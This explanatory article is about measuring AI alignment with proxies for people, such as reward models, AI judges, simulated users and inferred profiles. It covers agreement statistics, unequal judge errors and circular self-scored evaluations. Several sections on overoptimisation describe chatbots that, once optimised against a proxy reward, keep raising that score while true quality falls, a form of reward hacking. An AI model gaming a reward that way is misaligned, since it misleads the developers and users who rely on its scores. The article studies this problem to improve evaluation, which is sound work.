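# Measuring AI alignment against a model of the person instead of the person

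## What is measured when a model stands in for a person

For the ordinary users of an assistant, AI alignment is the fit between what the system does and what they want from it. Measuring that fit requires someone to judge which of two answers is better. People are slow and expensive judges, so researchers and developers often use a second model as a proxy for them. The proxy may predict how much people would like an answer, compare answers when instructed to, or play the user. How much its judgments reveal about the person depends on its errors and on what one wants to conclude.

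*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) describes an evaluation run without the people being modeled. The team took public posts from the social network Bluesky, had a language model write a short biography of each user, and trained chatbots on answers tailored to such biographies. To test whether the tailoring worked, they gave a language model a biography, a question from a public benchmark and a chatbot's answer, and had it mark the answer from 1 to 10. For Gemma3 4B, a small chatbot model from Google, the average mark rose from 6.64 to 7.46. The Bluesky users never saw the answers, but nine graduate students checked the marking by reading the same biographies and comparing pairs of answers. Their majority vote agreed with the language model in 90% of cases, though they were also guessing what a stranger would like.

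*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared users' own choices with those of models standing in for them. The study's 87 participants supplied queries from their ChatGPT histories, along with a profile of facts and recent events from their lives. For each query, a chatbot wrote one answer with some of these memories and one without, and the participant chose between them. Where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer written with memories 45.0% of the time. A language model given the same memories chose it in 67.2% of comparisons, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would) in 81.1%. Relying on either model would have led to the conclusion that memory improves the answers, which the users' own choices do not support. The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a large difference to the answer, so the figures do not describe an average query.

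### The proxies

The main kinds of proxy differ in what they take in, what they put out, and how much human data lies behind them.

| Proxy | What goes in | What comes out | Human data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and a response | A number that predicts how much people would prefer the response | Many people's choices between pairs of responses, usually pooled |
| AI judge | Instructions, a prompt and one or more responses; sometimes a user profile or a model answer | A score or a choice, often with an explanation | Often none for the task at hand, only the language model's general training, which usually includes human feedback |
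| Simulated user | A description of a person and the conversation so far | The user's next message, and sometimes a rating afterwards | Whatever lies behind the description, which may be a real person or an invention |
| Inferred profile | A person's posts, conversations or other records | A description of traits and preferences | One person's behaviour, usually recorded for another purpose |
| Digital twin | One person's past answers and a new question | A prediction of that person's answer | The past answers |

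A chatbot or a judge uses an inferred profile to work out what a person would want. Li and colleagues built their profiles by giving a language model up to 100 posts per user, one at a time, and instructing it to note anything each post revealed about its writer. A post about taking 5,252 photographs in one night yielded the label "Photography Lover". A second prompt removed duplicates and contradictions from the list of labels and condensed the rest into a paragraph. The team later broke 50 profiles into 1,288 separate claims, and a language model from another company found support in the posts for 88% of them. So the profiles are mostly faithful to the posts, but the check did not test whether they can be used to infer what their subjects would want from an answer about travel.

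Evaluations often chain proxies together. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), researchers prompted a language model with a user profile to reply to the assistant as that user, then prompted the judge that compared the answers with the same profile. In the Bluesky experiment, one model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the profiles and the tailored answers for training and also marked the results, although a second judge from another model family gave nearly the same ranking. An evaluation is circular when its standard of success also helped produce or select what it scores. The usual safeguard is a held-out human judgment, one that was used in neither the system nor the proxy.

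### From choices to scores

Most reward models start from pairwise preference data. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one, and the record holds the prompt, both responses and the choice. To get from choices to numbers, researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a reward $R$ and lets the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

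$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,a) - R(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the responses, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. If $a$ has a reward of 2.0 and $b$ a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so $a$ is predicted to win about 73 comparisons in 100. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In this example, a recorded vote for $a$ carries a penalty of $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, and a vote for $b$ a penalty of 1.31, so a run of votes for $b$ would raise $b$'s reward and lower $a$'s.

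This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so you can't tell from one reward alone whether an answer is good.

Pooling annotators' votes can also hide their individual preferences. If half the annotators choose $a$ 95% of the time and the other half choose $b$ 95% of the time, the pooled votes split evenly and the fitted difference is zero. The reward model then scores the two options equally, even though every annotator strongly prefers one of them. He, Qi and colleagues point out in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) that matching the consensus of a crowd does not guarantee a match with any one evaluator.

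### How AI judging began

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for replacing annotators with language models. In one of them, *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues wanted a cheap way to test methods that learn from human feedback. They built 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model and the prompt. This pool produced 1,000 judgments for $12, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. It agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, while another crowdworker agreed 66% of the time. For training data, they also flipped a quarter of the simulated choices at random to mimic the inconsistency of real annotators. Without that noise, the simulator gave misleading results about how far training could go before it stopped helping.

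*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge could compare two answers, mark a single answer, or mark an answer against a reference solution. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons that neither side called a tie, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with the experts ranged from about 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% where one system was far better, so a high average can come largely from easy cases.

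Besides costing less, a model judge is faster than human raters, and its evaluations are easier to repeat. A developer can rerun the same judge on every new version of a system, whereas in *AlpacaFarm* each new system meant paying crowdworkers another $242. The evaluations are repeatable only while the model behind the judge stays the same, and commercial models change with updates.

Research on tailoring chatbots to individuals now commonly uses models to stand in for people, but checks on this practice have lagged. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the Association for Computational Linguistics, a main venue for language research. Eighteen used AI judges as a measure of success, and only 10 of those tested the judge's reliability. Only two of the 31 papers ran online studies in which real users provided the inputs and rated the tailored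 results.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers mostly validate an AI judge by comparing its scores with human ones, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues observe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). A few statistics recur:

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with Pearson's version using the scores themselves and Spearman's only their ranks.
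- Kendall's tau takes every pair of systems and subtracts the share that two rankings put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, as a fraction of the most that could be had beyond chance.

For the graduate students in the Bluesky experiment, agreement on a two-way choice was 90%. Chance alone gives about 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of 0.80.

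An agreement score means little unless the reader knows who is being compared. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three people and five language models which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given prompt. The average kappa was 0.43 among the people and 0.60 among the models, but 0.30 between people and models. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence that either would agree with people.

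### Three conclusions from one evaluation

The same judgments can be used to rank systems, to estimate how good a system is, or to infer what a particular person prefers, and one of these conclusions can be wrong while the others are right. *AlpacaFarm* shows the difference between the first two quite clearly, because for four existing systems only the judges changed. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred a system's answer to that of a fixed reference, here an older OpenAI model called Davinci003.

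| System | Win rate, simulated annotators | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Both columns rank the four systems in the same order, so the simulated column is enough to choose correctly among them. The scores differ by 5 to 9 points, however, and ChatGPT clearly beat the reference according to the simulated annotators but only barely according to people. Across all the systems compared, including several that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the Spearman correlation between the simulated and the human results was 0.98.

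Even when the rank correlation is high, simulated annotators and people can disagree about which of the top systems is better. The simulated annotators put ChatGPT well ahead of the team's best system, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, at 61.4% to 46.8%. People put the small model slightly ahead, at 55.1% to 52.9%. This comparison is less clean than the one in the table because the version that people judged was also trained on human feedback instead of simulated feedback.

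Absolute scores can differ even between two AI judges. When Li and colleagues had a second judge re-mark the answers, the ranking of models hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.945), but one judge was harsher by about a point out of ten. That gap is similar in size to the 0.82 points that Gemma3 4B gained from tailoring. The finding that tailoring raised scores can still hold, because a harsher judge marks down both versions of the chatbot alike. But saying that the tailored chatbot "scores 7.46" means little without naming the judge.

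Predicting one person's preference is harder still, because errors no longer average out over people. In a study by He and colleagues, 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments, and language models predicted each annotator's choices, including "neutral". Showing the model a few of that annotator's earlier judgments, with the annotator's spoken reasons, improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a general-purpose judge. The general-purpose judge evidently lacks some of the information that determines an individual's choices.

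### Whose judgment, and how steady it is

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, distinguish first-person judgment, made by the person the answer is meant for, from third-person judgment, made by someone working from a description of that person. A third-person judge can be a human, like the graduate students in the Bluesky experiment, or an AI given a profile.

Dong and colleagues tested how well third-person judgment matches first-person judgment. They gave GPT-4 people's profiles and asked which of two responses each person had favoured. It was right 73% of the time on PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by 1,500 participants around the world, and 64% on OpinionQA, which draws on American opinion surveys. Guessing would give 50%. They then gave crowdworkers the same profiles and questions for 300 of the survey cases. A majority vote of three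 crowdworkers was right in 63.3% of these cases, and GPT-4 in 62.3%.

Replacing the AI judge with human outsiders therefore gained almost nothing, which suggests that much of the problem was in the profiles. Knowing that somebody is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like. This also limits what the graduate students' check can establish, since two outsiders who read the same description may agree nine times in ten and still both be wrong about the person described. Zhang and colleagues, whose own human judges were also outsiders, conclude that ideally the user should judge a personalised answer.

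People don't always repeat their first-person judgments, so a proxy should not be penalized for failing to predict the inconsistent ones. A self-consistency baseline accounts for this by measuring how often people agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their first choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of cases, with 73.9% for preferences they had first called strong and 58.6% for slight ones. On the strong preferences, the AI judge matched users 58.1% of the time, which is poor even against the 73.9% baseline and only slightly above the 55.0% that always choosing the untailored answer would have scored. A model that the researchers trained on other participants' first-person choices reached 72.8%.

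The baseline is useful for comparison, but a proxy can exceed it. Suppose a person leans towards one answer and picks it 80% of the time. Two separate judgments by that person agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the rate in the study. A proxy that always picked the person's preferred answer would match any single judgment 80% of the time, which is more often than the person agrees with themselves.

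In measurement theory, which Chehbouni and colleagues apply to AI judges, this kind of inconsistency is random error, and it averages out over many judgments. A judge that picks the tailored answer in 67% of cases where users pick it in 45% has a systematic error, which adding more cases does not reduce. Because the 68% baseline comes from only 75 repeated judgments, random error could easily put it ten points off in either direction.

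## How errors in the model of the person change a result

In the simplest kind of judgment, a person either approves of an answer or doesn't, and the proxy predicts which. An answer is good here if the person would approve of it and bad otherwise. The proxy can err by rejecting a good answer or approving a bad one, and statisticians describe these errors with two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that the proxy approves, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it rejects.

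### The rate that a proxy reports

Let $t$ be a system's true approval rate. A share $t$ of its answers is good, and the proxy approves a fraction $q_1$ of those. The remaining $1-t$ is bad, and the proxy wrongly approves a fraction $1-q_0$ of those. Adding the two gives the approval rate that the proxy reports:

$$p = t\,q_1 + (1-t)(1-q_0)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to win rates, where $t$ is the win rate that people's own choices would give.

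Collecting the terms in $t$ turns the formula into a straight line:

$$p = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,t + (1 - q_0)$$

If the approval rate a proxy reports is plotted against the true rate, a perfect proxy gives a line that starts at zero and has a slope of 1. When a proxy wrongly approves some answers and wrongly rejects others, the line starts above zero and is flatter, so the proxy overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge reports the correct rate only when the true rate is 75%. It reports 60% when people approve 50% of a system's answers, and 84% when they approve 90%. The reported rate alone is not enough to work out the true rate $t$, but researchers can use a small sample of human labels to estimate the judge's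 sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, then solve for $t$.

### Equal and unequal errors

Suppose people approve 70% of system A's answers and 65% of system B's. For both systems, the proxy approves 90% of the answers people approve and 20% of the answers they reject. Its approval rates are then 69% for A and 65.5% for B, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, but A is still ahead. In general, let $q_1$ be the share of people's approvals that the proxy matches, and $q_0$ the share of their rejections that it matches. When both systems have the same $q_1$ and $q_0$, the term $1-q_0$ cancels and the measured gap is the true gap times $q_1 + q_0 - 1$. The ranking stays the same as long as the proxy is more likely to approve an answer people approve than one they reject.

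Now suppose that B's bad answers are more polished than A's, and the proxy wrongly approves 50% of them.

| Out of 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 70 | 65 |
| Good answers that the proxy approves | 63 | 58.5 |
| Bad answers that the proxy approves | 6 | 17.5 |
| Approvals that the proxy reports | 69 | 76 |

B now leads by 7 points, although people prefer A. Scoring more answers with the same proxy makes this wrong ranking look more reliable. With 100 answers from each system, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 12 points, so a careful reader would treat the result as inconclusive. With 10,000 answers from each, the margin is about 1.2 points, and the same reader would feel certain that B is better.

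Because the errors are unequal, the proxy's approval of a single answer is also more reliable for A than for B. The person would approve 63 of the 69 answers from A that the proxy approves (91%), and 58.5 of the 76 from B (77%).

Much smaller differences in error can reverse the result of a close comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a team that has improved its system's true success rate by 2 points, to 65%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on both versions would report a gain of 1.7 points. But if the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's answers, it misses another 1.95 good answers per hundred (3% of 65) and reports a loss of 0.25 points.

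Schultzberg also proves that unequal errors can shift the reported gap by at most the difference in sensitivity or the difference in specificity, whichever is larger. They therefore cannot reverse a ranking when the true gap, after the shrinkage that equal errors would cause, is larger than both differences. Wide gaps between systems often meet this condition, but changes that move approval by only a point or two rarely do.

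In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated annotators' errors affected some systems more than others, but the ranking of four existing systems still held because the gaps between them were wide. The simulated annotators put GPT-4 55 points ahead of Davinci001, while people put it 37 points ahead. Errors that affect all systems equally can only shrink a gap, so the simulated annotators' errors must have differed between the systems.

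### Unequal errors in practice

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which an AI judge ranked two small chatbots in the wrong order. The chatbots, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. By the answer key, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge's decisions gave 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen. The judge's results alone gave no sign of the error, because the 95% interval for Qwen's lead of nearly 13 points ran from about 8 to 17 points.

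Most of the difference was in sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. On a separate set of questions, this was 98.8% for Qwen and 74.6% for Gemma. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead, by 11.5 points, so anyone using it to check the first judge would have found that the two agreed.

On law questions, Mistral Large overstated each chatbot's accuracy by about 39 points but reported the gap between them to within a tenth of a point. It passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, when the correct figures under the answer key were 33.4% and 30.8%. Fiedler attributes the accurate gap to luck, since the two errors happened to cancel. On the same questions, the second judge put Qwen 4 points ahead of Gemma. All these tests used an answer key as the standard, so they show how a judge's errors can vary between systems but not how often judges misread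 people's preferences.

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem since the 1950s as differential misclassification. If a medical test misses more cases in one group than in another, it distorts the comparison between the groups, even if it is accurate overall. Crayton (2026) applies this to experiments that compare prompts in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Six chatbots answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) Yet the share of harmless replies it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

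Those two percentages come from 1 reply in 38 and 7 in 21, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates across the prompts. Crayton's comparison on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. By the scorer's labels, a follow-up expressing confidence in the chatbot's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral follow-up. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study measures disagreement between two scorers rather than error relative to human judgments.

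Personalisation research is especially prone to unequal error because the systems being compared often differ in the feature that a judge may overvalue, such as the use of memories in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A judge given a profile can easily detect that an answer uses it, but will find it harder to tell whether the person wanted that.

An evaluation can also be precise but only weakly related to what people do. Schultzberg tested this on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Random error accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the rating changes. But even after a correction for noise, the rating changes explained only about 2% of the variation in how the new headlines affected clicks. The weak link isn't surprising,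 because the model was rating clarity and not the power to attract clicks.

### Selecting by the proxy's score

Developers also use proxies to choose which answer to keep or which version of a system to release, and to train systems to score higher. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the proxy errs in its favour, so all these uses select for errors as well as quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

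Random error alone makes the proxy overstate the quality of the answer it selects. Suppose that answer quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Out of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score will score about 3.5 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above average, because half of the excess score is error. Selecting by true quality would give an answer about 2.5 above average. Selecting by the proxy still improves quality, and selecting from more answers improves it further.

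Quality falls only if the proxy's errors grow as selection gets stronger. This can happen when stronger selection favours answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after answers have become too long for people. The proxy's score then keeps rising while the quality it was meant to track levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

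### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Tracking it accurately takes more human judgments than they could reasonably buy, so they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

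They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has the chatbot write $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the chatbot. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To express how far the optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a given prompt, it compares the probability that the optimised chatbot $\pi$ gives to an answer $y$ with the probability that the original chatbot $\pi_0$ gives to it, averaged over the optimised chatbot's answers:

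$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

KL, measured in nats, is zero if the two chatbots behave identically, and it grows as the optimised one produces answers the original would seldom have given. For best-of-n, the researchers calculated it as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 nats for 4 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward over the original chatbot:

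$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast the gain builds up, and $\beta$ determines how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL, the gain is back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold for very small $d$, where its slope would be infinite. For both methods, the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

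Past the peak, the proxy therefore ranks each further step of optimisation above the last, while the gold model ranks it below. As with systems A and B, the ranking flips because the proxy's errors favour one side of the comparison, but here the optimisation produced the unequal errors.

The best-of-n curve also passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then held for up to 60,000. They also varied the ingredients:

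- Larger proxies reached a higher peak of gold reward, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.
- A chatbot of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.
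- Reinforcement learning used up far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL cannot be used to compare the two methods.

Developers often add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the chatbot close to the original model. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early and did not improve the score at any given KL. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

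The gold standard here was itself a reward model, so the experiment simulated the problem without measuring any people. Unlike people, the gold model applies a single set of preferences with complete consistency, and it shares its basic design with the proxies. Its consistency may well matter, as the need for added noise in *AlpacaFarm* suggests. People's labels can also differ from what they actually want, and Gao and colleagues name the omission of this difference as their main limitation. It is reasonable to expect scores from human judges to rise and then fall too, but the KL at which the gold score peaked is weak evidence of where theirs would peak.

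A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts how well it will stand up to optimisation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies for it. They compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible gain a chatbot achieved when optimised against it. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different results. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test pairs included answers that the gold model ranked highly. A test set of ordinary answers can miss errors that appear only once a chatbot has learned to score well.

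### Fresh comparisons and the preference budget

A common remedy is to work in rounds. After some optimisation, developers collect new comparisons of the current chatbot's answers, retrain the reward model on them and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds together cover the distance $d$, the final gold reward is $\beta d \ln k$ higher than if a single round covers it. Each extra round therefore adds less. The second adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and the fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

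Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a reward model in place of human annotators. Each round supplied new comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round of optimisation restarted from the original chatbot. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed, but for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and nothing the team tried eliminated overoptimisation.

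Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting each round from the original chatbot was safest, because a chatbot that had overoptimised seldom recovered with further training. The chatbot had only 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems.

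Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2M)\}}$$

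The two terms reflect two limits on a search for the best answer. The best of $N$ random draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, and picking it uses roughly $\ln N$ nats, so a limit of $K$ nats allows about as much improvement as choosing freely among $e^K$ answers. The other limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about the rest, so no method can expect to do better than picking the best of those $2M$. The full version of the result lowers this second limit further when comparisons made for one prompt are of little use for others.

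The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times the data supports roughly twice the KL and raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over the same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve in $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the data for this proxy don't establish the exact form, but they rule out growth in proportion to $M$ (57.1%) or its square root (80.3%). For the two larger proxies, the predicted curve also fit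 better than $\ln M$ when the labels were free of noise. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The prediction hasn't yet been tested with human preferences, so nobody knows how many nats of optimisation are safe for a given number of human votes.

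## Reward models that score the answers they helped to produce

Overoptimisation can be detected only when something other than the proxy scores the result. Gao and colleagues used a gold model for this. Research on personalised chatbots often has no second standard, and some studies measure success by how highly a reward model scores the answers it helped to choose. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares this measure with what the users themselves had written.

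### Guiding a chatbot as it writes

Training a separate chatbot for every user would cost too much for a large service. A cheaper method, reward-guided decoding, keeps one chatbot for everybody and lets a reward model influence each word that it writes. The reward model can be personal, with a few parameters fitted to one user's past choices. Rezk and colleagues used the version from *ARGS* (2024), which builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

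1. The chatbot reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives each possible next token a probability.
2. The procedure keeps only the most probable tokens.
3. The reward model scores the text with each of these tokens added.
4. The procedure combines the two numbers and writes the token with the highest total.

The total for a token $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = \ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

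where $\pi$ is the chatbot's probability, $r$ is the reward, $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward. Suppose the chatbot gives "novel" a probability of 0.5 and "fast" 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0.1 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are −0.59 and −0.81, so the next word is "novel". With $\lambda = 2$ they are −0.49 and −0.01, and it is "fast".

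Reward models usually learn from complete answers, but here they have to score fragments. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that the score for a third of a long response correlated only weakly with the score for the whole. GenARM, one of the reward models that Rezk and colleagues tested, learns to score token by token to avoid this problem, but its results had the same weaknesses as the other models' results.

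### Researchers' own titles as the standard

The team built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP to have something to compare the guided text with. It draws on an existing collection of researchers' abstracts and their titles. For each abstract, the preferred answer is the real title, and the rejected answer is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The team had first used machine-written titles as the rejected answers, but a simple classifier could spot them by their style. The team trained the reward models on about 49 pairs from each of 485 researchers, then adapted them to 126 new researchers, using some of each person's pairs and keeping the others for testing.

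The real title also provides a standard for new text. The guided chatbot writes a title for an abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many single words it shares with the researcher's own, regardless of order. The usual ROUGE-1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the chatbot's words that appear in the real title and the share of the real title's words that the chatbot used. If the real title is "Measuring Alignment with Simulated Users" and the chatbot writes "Simulated Users for Measuring Chatbot Alignment", the shares are 4 in 6 and 4 in 5, and the score is 73 out of 100.

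### Wins by the reward model's own scores

Rezk and colleagues had each reward model compare the titles it had guided with titles the same chatbot wrote without guidance. The table gives the results for the largest chatbot, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Pooled reward models learn one set of preferences from all users, and personal ones also have parameters for each user.

| Reward model | Type | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
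|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | Pooled | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| Global RM | Pooled | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Global RM-v2 | Pooled | 84.7% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRE | Personal | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| LoRE-Alt | Personal | 85.0% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| MPU | Personal | 65.3% | 61.5% | 45.6 |
| MPU-Avg | Personal | 67.3% | 69.9% | 45.9 |
| PReF | Personal | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | Personal | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
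| None (unguided) | | | | 45.5 |

Global RM-v2 rated its guided titles higher in 84.4% of cases, while their overlap with the researchers' titles fell from 45.5 to 38.9. The overlap varied by about 4 points between training runs, but it fell at all four chatbot sizes, by 8 to 11 points at the three smaller ones. With the 3-billion-parameter chatbot, GenARM rated its own guided titles higher in 100% of cases, while ROUGE-1 fell from 44.9 to 43.3. The best results in the table are only half a point above the unguided chatbot. The team had chosen the guidance weight $\lambda$ partly by ROUGE-1, which should have helped the guided titles.

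This evaluation is circular because the procedure picks words that the reward model scores highly, and the same scores then determine whether the procedure counts as successful. Even a reward model that only counted the letter "e" would give higher scores to the titles it guided almost every time.

A self-judged win rate shows whether guidance raised the reward. With VPL it apparently didn't, since the win rate was below 50%. But a high win rate isn't evidence that users would like the result. According to Rezk and colleagues, earlier work on reward-guided decoding, including *ARGS*, evaluated outputs with the same reward model that had guided them, which may explain why the earlier results looked so much better than theirs.

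### From ranking pairs to writing text

The usual measure of a personalised reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, or how often it scores the answer a user chose above the one they rejected. This test isn't circular, because the reward model produced neither answer. Developers want to use this test to choose a reward model that will improve a chatbot's writing, but that requires a further step.

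Rezk and colleagues first checked whether an accurate reward model makes the guidance formula accurate. For each pair of answers, they added up the formula's scores over all the tokens in each answer, and counted how often the chosen answer had the higher total. On TLDR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts with human preferences, Kendall's tau between the two accuracies was 0.31 for the smallest chatbot and 0.08 and 0.09 for two larger ones. A tau of 0.31 means that the two measures rank about 65% of pairs of methods in the same order, and 0.08 means about 54%, compared with 50% by chance. LoRE's accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% as a reward model to about 81% in the formula. MPU's fell from 76.8% to between 50% and 55%, below the chatbots' 62% to 65% with no reward model. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29. With only eight methods to rank on TLDR, these correlations are rough,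 and a moderate link is still possible.

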